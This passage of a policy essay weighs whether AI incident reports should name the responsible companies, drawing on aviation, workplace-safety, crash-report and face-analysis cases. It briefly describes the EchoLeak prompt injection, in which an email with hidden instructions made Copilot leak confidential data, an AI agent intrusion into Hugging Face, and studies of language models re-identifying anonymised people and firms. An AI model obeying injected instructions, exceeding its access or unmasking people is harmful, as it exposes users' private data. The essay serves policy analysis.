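Traffic had only just returned to its 2019 level, so more flights can hardly explain a twentyfold increase. People were probably reporting more of what they saw, though some hazards had also grown. Incidents with unauthorised drones, for example, rose from 8 to 46 in a single year. The absence of serious incidents shows an improvement only if Belgium had serious incidents before, and even then better equipment or training might be the cause.

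### From pilots to AI companies

The FAA's waiver of penalties for pilots who file reports works partly because someone else may have evidence of the mistake. Controllers may see an aircraft enter the wrong airspace whether or not the pilot reports it. If the FAA finds out and the pilot has not filed a report, it can impose the full penalty, which gives the pilot a reason to file.

Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on CircleID's article, argued that a scheme for AI companies would lack this advantage. Accascina had compared ASRS with SAFE, a proposed exchange through which companies would share AI failures. Flores replied that companies could decline to volunteer evidence that no outsider could see. He also doubted that lawmakers or voters would grant AI providers immunity. Accascina answered that a shared record would be better than none. That may be true, but it gives a reluctant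 company no reason to contribute.

Outsiders sometimes detect AI failures. In one of Flores's own examples, OpenAI's AI agents gained access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion several days before OpenAI disclosed it. A failure that stays inside a company's computers is much easier to hide. With the scheduling assistant, each party can see only part of the failure. A patient can see that her appointment is missing, the hospital holds the logs that show how many others disappeared, and the software company knows what it changed in the update.

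An AI scheme would also protect a different party. A pilot who reports a dangerous approach risks his own licence, and he may have to fly the same approach next week. A company may profit from selling a faulty tool to new customers while existing customers remain unaware of the fault. ASRS conceals the identities of airlines as well as pilots, but it does not depend on airlines to report, because their employees can write directly to NASA. An AI scheme that accepted reports only from companies would lose that advantage.

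Employees of AI companies could report to an outside body too, though they might have less support. Unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes, and Wei and Heim point out that the AI industry has virtually no unions. They also doubt that AI companies would cooperate as airlines have, because developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. NASA (2017) describes ASRS as a system for learning, and explicitly not one for accountability, enforcement or whistleblowing.

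Supporters of confidentiality reasonably reply that companies, like pilots, disclose a failure only when disclosure harms them less than silence. Threatening to publish their names makes disclosure riskier, so the public may learn neither which company failed nor what could be learned from the failure. If only the company has the evidence, offering confidentiality may be the easiest way to get it.

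Suppose a company cares only about money. It will report a failure when *D* < *p* × *S*, where *D* is the cost of reporting, *p* is the chance that the failure comes out anyway, and *S* is what the company would lose if it came out after the company had kept quiet.

In an invented case, the software company behind the scheduling assistant would lose $1 million if someone exposed a failure it hadn't reported. A confidential report would cost it $50,000 in staff time and legal advice, while a named report would cost $500,000 because some customers would leave. If the chance of exposure is 2%, staying silent has an expected cost of $20,000, so the company reports under neither system. At 10%, the expected cost is $100,000, so it reports only if it can do so confidentially. At 60%, the expected cost is $600,000, so it reports under either system.

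Confidentiality changes the company's decision only in the middle case. It cannot bring in failures that a company can almost certainly keep hidden, unless reporting is almost no burden or brings some benefit. When exposure is likely, confidentiality has a drawback, because the authority would be hiding a name that the company was already prepared to disclose. Real companies may report out of conscience, or stay silent because nobody has calculated the risk, but the example shows why the pilots' bargain depends on the chance of being caught on radar as well as on trust.

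An authority can discourage silence through inspections, protection for employees who speak out, and fines for failing to report. Denmark's reform protected controllers who reported and allowed fines for those who didn't. A system for AI companies that copied only the protection would leave out the fines.

One reason for secrecy applies more strongly to AI than to aviation. A useful report about an AI agent may contain its messages, memory and activity logs, which can include personal data or details that help an attacker. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that such reports could leak, and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. These risks are a strong reason to restrict access to the technical record, but a much weaker reason to conceal which company was involved, since an authority can usually publish the company's name without the logs.

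## What does naming the responsible organisation achieve?

Publishing a company's name achieves something only if somebody acts on it. In the invented hospital case, a patient who learns that the scheduling assistant lost her booking can claim compensation for the delay. Another hospital can buy a different product. Rival software companies may test their own updates more carefully to stay out of the news. A journalist can compare the software company's account with what patients and clerks remember. Naming may work well for one of these purposes and badly for another.

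### Redress for the people harmed

The patient can't make a claim against a company she has never heard of, and she may not know that software was involved. The same thing can happen after a car crash. US carmakers must tell NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, about certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) matched some of Tesla's reports to fatal crashes that the news had covered as ordinary accidents. A family that relied on that coverage would have had no reason to ask whether Tesla's software had contributed.

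Redress doesn't always require a public record. The hospital could write to all the affected patients and tell them which product failed, even though the published warning named neither company. Publicity matters more when a company doesn't know whom it harmed, or would rather not tell them. Public records of earlier cases can also help a patient show that the company knew about the fault and kept selling the product, which would strengthen the patient's claim.

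### Deterring other companies

The best evidence on deterrence comes from workplace safety. In 2009 OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, began sending local newspapers and trade publications a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine that met the regional cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000. According to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020), David Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, hoped the releases would educate and deter other companies in the same industry and area.

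OSHA is more likely to publicise a workplace's violations if the fine is above a cutoff. Workplaces with fines just above and just below the cutoff should otherwise be much alike, so comparing what happens near them can show whether publicity affects other employers. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) made this comparison using inspections over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near workplaces just above the cutoff than near those just below it. The average near workplaces below the cutoff was 2.3.

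OSHA did not follow its rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection for each release. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports this as a 73% fall. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. He also found fewer injuries at the other workplaces.

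Johnson's estimate of a 73% fall is uncertain. Its standard error was 0.64, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations per inspection. The estimate was also smaller over a wider area, at 0.66 fewer violations within 50 km. That would be a fall of 30%, which is still a large effect for a press release.

Other employers might have improved because the releases taught them about a hazard, or because they feared the same publicity. Their violations of the rules that the first workplace had broken fell by 0.22 per inspection, and their violations of all other rules fell by the same amount. Learning alone should have reduced only the first kind, so employers seem to have done more than fix the problems OSHA had publicised. They may have learned something too, because the first kind fell by a larger proportion, about 25% compared with 15%.

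Publicity reduced violations only where workers had some power. Within 10 km, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection in areas where unions were common and had practically no effect where they were rare. Johnson argues that employers improved safety to avoid costly responses from their workers. Patients who use a scheduling assistant have no union, and neither do most employees of AI companies. Naming an AI provider may therefore deter others mainly when its customers can put pressure on it, as a large hospital group could by threatening to cancel its contract.

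The evidence that publicity improved the named workplace itself is weaker. Later inspections found 1.4 fewer violations at workplaces just above the cutoff than at those just below. When Johnson left out inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference shrank to 0.64, with a margin of error that included zero.

A press release can also be unfair to the company it names. According to the legal website JD Supra, employers complained that the releases treated OSHA's first citation as final, and that officials issued no update when they later withdrew it. The Department of Labor, which oversees OSHA, eventually told its agencies to stop issuing releases after initial citations except in extraordinary circumstances. OSHA has since resumed the practice. Its *News Releases* (2026) include an August announcement of citations against a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer, with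 $496,000 in proposed fines.

### The face-analysis audit

Researchers have also tested the effect of naming AI companies. In May 2017, an audit called Gender Shades examined commercial programs that IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii had built to guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The auditors sent the companies their findings without company names in December 2017, then published them with the names in February 2018.

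Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each program's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best.

| Company | Named in first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
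| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions of their programs within seven months of the audit's publication. The new versions were clearly fairer on this test and had lower overall error rates. At least two of the companies mentioned the audit when they announced their updates.

It is harder to say whether the named companies improved more than unnamed ones. Nobody had tested the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse start. The named companies also received the results about two months before the public did, and IBM had figures from an updated program ready when the audit came out. A private warning might have been enough to prompt that work, although IBM knew that publication would follow.

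The auditors published results for three named competitors at once, which may also have mattered. Each company could see how it compared with the others, and any that did nothing risked looking worse once its rivals had fixed their programs. A warning about one unnamed product would not have put that pressure on any of them.

### Surgeons' report cards

Names also let buyers choose between suppliers. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, greater transparency should help competition and let consumers make better-informed decisions. Heart surgery shows how this can go wrong. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish individual hospitals' and surgeons' death rates after bypass operations. Officials adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not automatically look worse.

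Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after the report cards appeared. They followed both surgery patients and people who had had heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery. A falling death rate among surgery patients could mean that surgeons had improved or that they were choosing healthier patients. Following heart attack patients helped to separate these explanations, because doctors cannot choose who has a heart attack.

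The report cards achieved some of what their supporters wanted, as patients ended up at hospitals better suited to their needs. But surgeons also shifted towards healthier patients. They could see signs of illness that the official risk adjustment missed, so they could improve their scores by turning away patients who were sicker than their records suggested. Overall, care cost more and patients did worse, especially the sicker ones. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

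A hospital worried about its published AI failures could also choose its cases, for example by letting the assistant book routine check-ups and leaving complicated appointments to the clerks. Unlike refusing to operate on somebody, this could be good for patients, because they would still get their appointments. Recording lost bookings as clerks' mistakes would be more worrying, as would withdrawing a useful AI service from the patients the hospital found hardest to serve.

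### What outsiders learned from crash reports

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. NHTSA says that before then it had few sources of prompt crash notifications, and that these varied between manufacturers. Its order covers driver-assistance systems, which can steer and brake but require the driver to pay attention throughout, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi.

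NHTSA relaxed some of the rules in April 2025. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect that June, companies must report a crash within five days of learning about it if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact and

- somebody died or went to hospital;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag inflated; or
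- a vehicle needed towing, but only if the crash involved an automated driving system.

For automated driving systems, companies must also file monthly reports of many lesser crashes, including those likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

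Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that agency staff often did not follow up for several days, and that most companies contacted staff directly about the most notable crashes anyway. The amendment also ended duplicate reports of the same crash and monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. Companies no longer have to report a crash that only led to a driver-assisted car being towed. In May 2026, after considering 14 public comments, the agency left the order, which then applied to 106 companies, unchanged.

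A company can't ask NHTSA to hide its name, but it can ask the agency to withhold three other details as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The public may therefore learn who was involved but not what happened, whereas ASRS publishes accounts of aviation incidents without naming those involved.

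Tesla withheld its account of every crash of its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, for most of their first year. Other robotaxi companies, including Waymo, published detailed accounts. Tesla argued that disclosure would harm it financially because competitors could use the information to judge its progress. In May 2026, it released the accounts of all 17 crashes, which Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduced.

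Nine of the 17 accounts describe another road user, or in one case a dog, running into the Tesla or into its path. In several of these, a driver hit the Tesla from behind while it was stationary or barely moving. In six others, the car hit something, such as a chain, a pole or a parked tow truck, while its own system was driving, although one of those crashes followed a punctured tyre. In the remaining two, a remote operator took over because the system needed help, and then drove the car into a fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other.

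These are Tesla's own descriptions, and nobody outside the company has checked them all, but they changed what outsiders could learn. While Tesla withheld them, readers could see its name and a count of 17 crashes, and could easily have blamed the software for all of them. The descriptions made Tesla's system look better than the count alone had, and they drew attention to a different hazard, the remote operators. Another robotaxi company could act on that information whichever competitor had supplied it. Electrek (2026) examined four later crashes that July and could tell that other parties had caused two of them.

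Tesla still withholds nearly all the crash descriptions from its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Lambert and his colleagues at Electrek, a news site about electric cars, try to work out what happened from the remaining details, such as the city, month, type of road and speed. They convert the recorded time to local time, compare it with the time given by police, and check that the vehicle and the death also match. This can connect a report to a known crash, but it can't recover the software version. Without the version, outsiders can't tell whether a group of crashes followed an update. Another hospital would want to know the same about the scheduling assistant's failures.

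Some important questions also remain open even when outsiders know which crash it was. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas had been standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, for reasons Tesla withheld.

Names also help outsiders question a company's own safety statistics. In a letter released in June by Senator Markey's office (2026), senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected that Tesla counted a crash against its driver-assistance system only if the system had been on within five seconds of the impact. NHTSA uses 30 seconds, which matters because a driver may switch the system off moments before a crash it helped to cause. Citing a Reuters investigation, the senators added that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was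 towed, a broader category that includes many milder crashes.

Wei and Heim doubt that public incident databases can bring much accountability on their own, beyond making people aware of harm. An outsider usually needs someone with legal powers to take up the complaint. In September 2026, a member of the public sent NHTSA three video links and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency opened a review in October to decide whether to investigate. That person could make the complaint only because the company was identifiable.

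### Did naming make Cruise hide the truth?

Critics of naming can reply that a company under public scrutiny has more reason to mislead the authorities. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is an example. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

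Cruise left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, not from Cruise. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. The department suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

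Fear of bad publicity probably contributed. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm found that managers had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the original collision. The managers emphasised the human driver's role and left out what the robotaxi did next. In its January 2024 report, the firm blamed poor judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that employees had meant to deceive them.

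Confidential reporting would not have removed this fear, because the crash happened on a city street and journalists already knew that a Cruise car was involved. Even ASRS, which excludes accidents, would not have protected the company. Cruise could not have hoped to conceal the crash, but it had a better chance of concealing the dragging, which fewer people knew about. A company decides separately whether to disclose each embarrassing fact, and may disclose those that everyone knows while leaving out the others.

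Public naming does not seem to have exposed the omission either. California's officials learned about the dragging because another agency knew more than they did. Under a confidential scheme, both agencies would still have known that Cruise was involved and could have compared their information in the same way. An anonymous report would have made that comparison much harder. The case is therefore a good argument for letting authorities know who was involved and see the original recording, but a weaker one for or against telling the public.

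### Do named counts punish companies that look harder?

A company that searches carefully for failures will find more of them. If an authority publishes how many failures each company reports, the careful company may look worse than one that never checks. Three things determine the published number:

*reported failures* = *N* × *r* × *d*

Here *N* is how often people use the system, *r* is the share of uses that go wrong, and *d* is the share of failures that the company finds and reports.

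Suppose two hospitals each use the scheduling assistant for 10,000 bookings. The first loses 1% of them, or 100, but its staff compare the assistant's messages with the calendar every evening and report 90. The second loses 2%, or 200, but relies on patients to complain and reports only 20. The second hospital's patients are twice as likely to lose a booking, yet the public sees 90 failures at the first hospital and 20 at the second.

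Crash reports have the same weakness. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the driver-assistance reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert believes drivers use Tesla's systems for more miles than any other carmaker's, which would raise *N*. Differences in *d* could matter too, because a company only has to report crashes it learns about, whether from the vehicle, a customer, a lawsuit or the news. A carmaker whose vehicles send back crash data will hear about some crashes that a competitor without such data would miss.

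Supporters of naming reply that an authority can publish rates instead of counts. Rates require data on use, but NHTSA doesn't make companies report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Markey and Blumenthal want it to. NHTSA has described the order as an early warning of defects that was never meant to produce comparable scores. Some companies publish their mileage anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that Waymo has driven more than 127 million driverless miles, with 80% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers.

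Using rates instead of counts would not help the careful hospital. Both hospitals made 10,000 bookings, so the rates are 0.9% for the first and 0.2% for the second, which is just as misleading as the counts. To correct for *d*, somebody has to look for failures independently. An auditor could check a random 2,000 bookings at each hospital, and would expect to find about 20 lost at the first and 40 at the second. Those numbers would vary a little by chance, but a sample of that size would usually show which hospital was worse.

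In both studies of naming, outsiders found the failures. OSHA publicised violations that its own inspectors had found, and the face-analysis auditors ran the same test on every company, so no company looked worse because it had searched harder for its own failures. Neither study shows what happens when an authority names a company for a failure the company itself reported, which is when naming is most likely to discourage reporting.

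The problem is smaller for the most serious failures. A carmaker may never hear about a scraped bumper, but police, relatives or journalists will usually notice a death, so companies' totals of fatal crashes should depend less on how hard they look. Even those totals can miss cases because, as the senators point out, a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have alerted the manufacturer.

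For less serious failures, an authority with auditors could publish the share of its own failures that each organisation finds. The auditors would estimate that the first hospital had lost about 100 bookings and reported 90% of them, while the second had lost about 200 and reported 10%. If those figures appeared beside the hospitals' names, the first hospital, which checked its calendar every evening, would benefit from being named.

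## What can still be learned once the names are removed?

If a safety organisation publishes the account of the lost bookings without names, staff at other hospitals can still check their own calendars. But they can't tell whether the first hospital has had the same problem three times, or whether the software company's fix worked there.

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between reconstructing one incident to find its causes and comparing many incidents to find patterns. Removing names does little harm to reconstruction if the technical details are kept, but it does much more harm to comparison because an analyst often needs to know which records concern the same organisation.

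### What survives and what is lost

A record without names can still show how a failure happened and which safeguard was missing, such as a daily check of booking confirmations against the calendar. Readers can also spot a fault that affects many users of the same model. If five unnamed hospitals lose bookings with the same version of the assistant, the software is a more likely cause than careless staff at all five.

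To see this, readers need to know the product and its version. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that every incident report give the exact version of the model and the system, partly so that investigators can group incidents that involve the same system. Readers of older ASRS records can't group incidents this way because the records lack the aircraft's make and model.

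Removing names hides repeat failures at the same deployer and makes duplicate reports harder to find. A patient, a hospital and a software company might all report the same lost booking. Without names or exact dates, the published records look like three failures. Staff who can still see the details can prevent this. An ASRS briefing describes how ASRS staff combine several reports on one event into a single database record. Outsiders who try to merge the de-identified records of two separate schemes have much less information for identifying duplicates.

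Removing names also makes rates harder to calculate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that analysts have to adjust counts for use. An analyst who doesn't know which hospitals are involved can't look up how many bookings each one makes, and so can't work out a rate for any one hospital. The analyst can still work out a rate for the whole product if the software company publishes its total use.

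Without names, it is also hard to check whether a repair worked. If reports of lost bookings fall from ten to four after a new version is released, the repair may have helped, or the worst-affected hospitals may have stopped using the product. An analyst would want to follow the same hospitals before and after they installed the new version. Version numbers help a little, because a report of the old failure in the new version shows that the repair did not work everywhere.

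### Nine reports from one firm

In a hypothetical example, 20 firms use an AI tool equally often and are equally likely to report a failure. An authority receives 40 reports in a year, so it would expect two from each firm, but one firm has filed nine.

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing a particular number of events when they occur independently at a steady average rate. If the average is *λ*, the chance of exactly *k* events is e^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!. To find the chance of nine or more, the authority adds up the chances of zero to eight and subtracts the total from 1:

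*P*(9 or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−2) × 2^*k* / *k*!, for *k* from 0 to 8, ≈ 0.0002

The authority would have been just as surprised by nine reports from any other firm, so it should ask how often at least one of the 20 would file that many by luck. Using the unrounded figure of 0.000237, the answer is

1 − (1 − 0.000237)^20 ≈ 0.005

or about 1 in 200. Luck is therefore a poor explanation. The firm may have set the tool up badly, but it may also look harder for failures than the others or have reported one failure several times. Its use matters as well. If it used the tool enough to expect six reports instead of two, it would file nine or more about 15% of the time. The calculation can't settle which explanation is right, but it gives the authority a good reason to telephone the firm.

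Once the names are removed, the public sees 40 reports, as it would if every firm had filed two. No statistical method can recover the group of nine from the total. Only the text of the reports might reveal it, for example if nine of them mention the same unusual software.

### A fault that happens five times

Names have a cost if they discourage reporting. In a second invented case, a fault in a widely used model causes one failure at each of five firms. A single report could look like a local mistake, so suppose an analyst needs at least two to suspect the model. If each firm reports its failure with probability *r*, independently of the others, then

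*P*(at least two reports) = 1 − (1 − *r*)^5 − 5*r*(1 − *r*)^4

The first term subtracted is the chance that nobody reports, and the second is the chance that exactly one firm does.

| Share of failures reported | Chance of at least one report | Chance of at least two |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 83% | 47% |
| 10% | 41% | 8% |
| 5% | 23% | 2% |

An analyst needs two reports to notice the pattern, so when reporting is rare, halving the reporting rate cuts the chance of noticing it to roughly a quarter. A sixfold drop in the rate, from 30% to 5%, cuts the chance about twentyfold.

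Suppose the reporting rate is 30% when reports are confidential and 5% when the authority publishes names. Publishing names would then leave most shared faults undetected, and the authority still could not reliably identify the bad firm. In the first example, total reports would fall from 40 to about seven, and the bad firm's reports from nine to one or two. Even if that firm filed two, at least one of 20 ordinary firms would do the same by chance about 60% of the time.

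The result depends on how much naming affects firms' reporting, and these rates are made up. In Denmark, controllers' reports of aircraft flying too close together rose about threefold when reporting became confidential and compulsory. If the reporting rate for AI failures rose similarly, from 10% to 30%, the chance of noticing the shared fault would rise from 8% to 47%. But when outsiders would discover a failure anyway, as with most fatal car crashes, naming may hardly affect reporting. Removing the names would then hide the firm with nine reports and bring in almost no extra reports.

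An authority that knows the names but does not publish them can count the nine reports and still receive enough to notice the shared fault. But the public has to trust the authority to count the reports and act on the result.

### Codes in place of names

The authority could let outsiders count each organisation's reports too by putting a persistent code, such as "Hospital 17", on all of that organisation's records. Readers could then see that nine reports came from Hospital 17 and whether the reports stopped after a repair. If the authority added the number of bookings, readers could calculate the number of reports per booking.

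NASA did something similar with a survey of pilots. The National Academies reviewed the public version and listed as one of its good features that an analyst could link all the numerical answers given by the same anonymous pilot. The release also included a separate file of actual flight hours, numbers of flights and main aircraft types.

The American rules on patient safety records are more cautious about codes. Under the rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a record no longer identifies a hospital if a qualified expert finds, and documents, that the risk of identification is very small. Alternatively, the organisation releasing the record can remove

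- names, addresses, telephone numbers, licence numbers and other direct identifiers;
- places smaller than a state, apart from the first three digits of a postcode if they cover more than 20,000 people;
- every part of the incident's date except the year; and
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The organization sharing the record must also have no actual knowledge that the recipient could identify the hospital from what is left. Removing the month makes it much harder to learn from software failures, because readers can no longer see whether lost bookings began just after an update.

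The rules allow one kind of code, which the organisation can use to trace a record back to its source. The organisation must not derive the code from information about the hospital, use it for anything else or reveal how the tracing works. This seems to rule out publishing a label such as "Hospital 17" so that outsiders can count that hospital's reports, at least for organisations that rely on the list of removals.

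The caution is reasonable because reports that may be harmless individually can together reveal which hospital a code refers to. One might mention a children's ward, another a flood and a third a recent merger. Once a reader uses such details to identify Hospital 17, they can link all its other reports to it too. The authority could issue a new code every year to limit the damage, but readers could then follow repeat failures only within a single year.

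### Broad categories and minimum group sizes

An authority can also publish less detail. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. "A hospital in the north-east" is safer to publish than "a 90-bed children's hospital in Vermont". But several broad categories can together still identify an organisation, for example if only one hospital in the region uses a particular type of assistant for scans.

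Categories can easily become too broad to be useful. According to Flight Safety Foundation (2009), the same review of NASA's pilot survey found that the questionnaires had combined very different parts of aviation, which nobody could separate afterwards. Analysts couldn't link an event to the type of aircraft or the conditions it flew in, which "severely hinders any meaningful analysis" of rates and trends for each type. The survey's designers caused this problem before anyone removed names, but an authority that merges categories to protect privacy would create the same one.

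In an example Ezell and colleagues take from earlier research, two self-driving car crashes involve the same vehicle and similar injuries. The car fails to deal with unexpected braking in one crash and misidentifies a stop sign in the other. A broad classification could treat them as the same kind of collision, although engineers would need to fix different things.

A minimum group size is a stricter version of the same idea, in which the authority publishes a category only if it contains at least, say, five reports. This protects rare cases by hiding them, but it also hides new faults, which are usually rare at first. In the second invented example, with five firms sharing a fault and 30% of failures reported, the fault would be published only 0.2% of the time if the minimum were five reports, and about 16% of the time if it were three.

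Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that somebody who knows the publication rule can file false reports to defeat it. For example, if a category is published only when it has at least five reports, a company could file four false ones about a competitor's product. If the category then appears, the company knows that it contains at least one genuine report. The authority can make this harder by adding random noise to its published counts, but in a small category the noise may obscure the real count.

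### Can a reader work out the name anyway?

Identifying an organisation from an unnamed account took knowledge and patience until recently, but language models have made it much easier. However, *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) found that even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised Swiss court decisions, though they did well on Wikipedia articles with the names removed. It concluded that the risk of re-identification was minimal in the vast majority of cases for the time being.

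By February 2026 that judgement was out of date for many kinds of text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent with internet access to link pseudonymous online profiles and anonymised interviews to real people, work that would take a human investigator hours. They also built a system for comparing large databases. It extracts revealing details from each text, searches for likely matches and then assesses the best ones.

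In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) measured how well the usual defences work. To be sure of the right answers, they had a language model write 822 interviews based on public information about real people who had discussed themselves on Reddit. The five best model set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

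The researchers then tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one set-up had identified. The table shows the average share that 12 set-ups identified.

| Defence | Share of people identified |
|---|---:|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Software masks names, places and similar terms | 62.0% |
| Software masks the terms and rewrites the text | 45.9% |
| A trained model removes phrases that helped earlier attackers | 35.1% |
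| A model replaces revealing details with false ones | 34.2% |
| The attacking model's instructions tell it to protect privacy | 21.6% |

After the masking, at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews. The software looked for names and similar terms, but ordinary phrases often revealed who the person was, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of time. False details worked better, but they would defeat the purpose of an incident record. Some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and found the right person anyway. Instructions to protect privacy lowered the identification rate most, but somebody who wants the name won't include them.

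These percentages overstate the risk for an average person, because everyone in the test had published a lot about themselves. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had anonymised, they found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks, though they had no list of names to confirm them. Hospitals and companies may be more like the people in the test, since they have websites and press releases, and their suppliers often advertise who their customers are.

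Some language models can also often identify companies after their names are removed. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, masked company names, stock-market symbols and people's names in 327 transcripts of calls between executives and financial analysts. A 27-billion-parameter language model named the exact stock-market symbol for 66% of the transcripts. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models picked the company behind a masked news item from four candidates in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for a guess made without reading the item. An openly available model was correct in only 32% of cases.

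An incident report would probably be harder to identify than an earnings call. The calls were public and concerned listed companies, so the originals may have been in the model's training data. A confidential report has never been public, and it may concern a small clinic that nobody writes about. But a reader can also search the web, and if a local newspaper has covered the lost bookings, that may be enough to identify the clinic. In Wen and Li's tests, once a search result contained the right person, the models identified them 91% of the time.

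Wrong answers also do harm. When a model found the right person in its search results but gave a different answer, it named a specific wrong person in 82% of cases. A hospital that never lost a booking could likewise be blamed for a competitor's failure.

Masking also removes information that readers need. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to predict cuts in companies' credit ratings from transcripts of conference calls, with and without masking. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so its training data could not have included the outcomes. The model predicted the cuts better from the original text. Keeping the numbers, or the names of companies and executives, recovered more of the lost information than keeping places or other terms.

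The researchers traced about 41% of the loss to cases where the model cited different evidence or none, and about 59% to cases where it judged the same passage differently without the context. Planned job cuts, for instance, can be a bad sign at a failing shop and a good one at a profitable technology company. Incident reports have the same difficulty as credit forecasts, since "The assistant lost [number] bookings at [hospital]" could describe a trivial fault or a disaster.

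Before publishing a record, a safety organisation could ask several models with web search to name the hospital, then remove the phrases that helped them. This can reduce the risk that a reader will identify the hospital. An expert who certifies a record under the American patient safety rules arguably has to consider this kind of search already, because the rules require the expert to judge what a recipient could work out using other reasonably available information.

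### What investigators need to know about an AI agent

Lost bookings could have several causes. The assistant might have had standing instructions to confirm appointments at once, the calendar might have been unavailable, or the assistant might have overlooked an error message from the calendar. Ezell and colleagues call these system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, respectively, though they don't assume that an AI agent thinks like a person. Each cause needs a different fix, and readers can't tell which one is needed from an account that mentions only the lost bookings.

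Information that explains an AI failure can also identify the people affected. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers discovered that an email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it, but Microsoft's public description left out the details that would explain why the assistant complied. An investigator would need the email, the model's inputs and outputs, its written reasoning, and a record of changes to Copilot's defences, and this material could also reveal whose mailbox it was.

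Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information that help find causes: activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools the system used. Pustozerova and colleagues add details that matter when somebody attacks an agent, such as whose permissions the agent was using. Neither paper rates how easily each detail identifies the deployer, but the usual contents of each give a fair idea.

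| Detail | What it helps to explain | Does it give the deployer away? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and system version | Whether failures at different firms share a fault | Rarely, unless the version was made for one customer |
| Settings, such as how random the output is | Whether investigators can reproduce the failure | Rarely |
| Record of software changes | Whether an update introduced the fault | Usually only the provider, unless the deployer made the changes |
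| Standing instructions (the system prompt) | Whether the agent did what it was told | Often, because they may contain the firm's name and policies |
| Users' messages and documents the agent read | Whether a request was unclear or contained an attack | Often, and they may identify patients or customers too |
| The model's written reasoning | Where the agent went wrong, though the text may not reflect how the model really reached its answer | Often, because it repeats parts of the messages and instructions |
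| Tools, their versions and their errors | Whether the calendar or another tool failed | Rarely for common tools, but often for in-house ones or unusual combinations |
| Times and places | Whether the failure followed an update or outage | Often, when combined with news reports |
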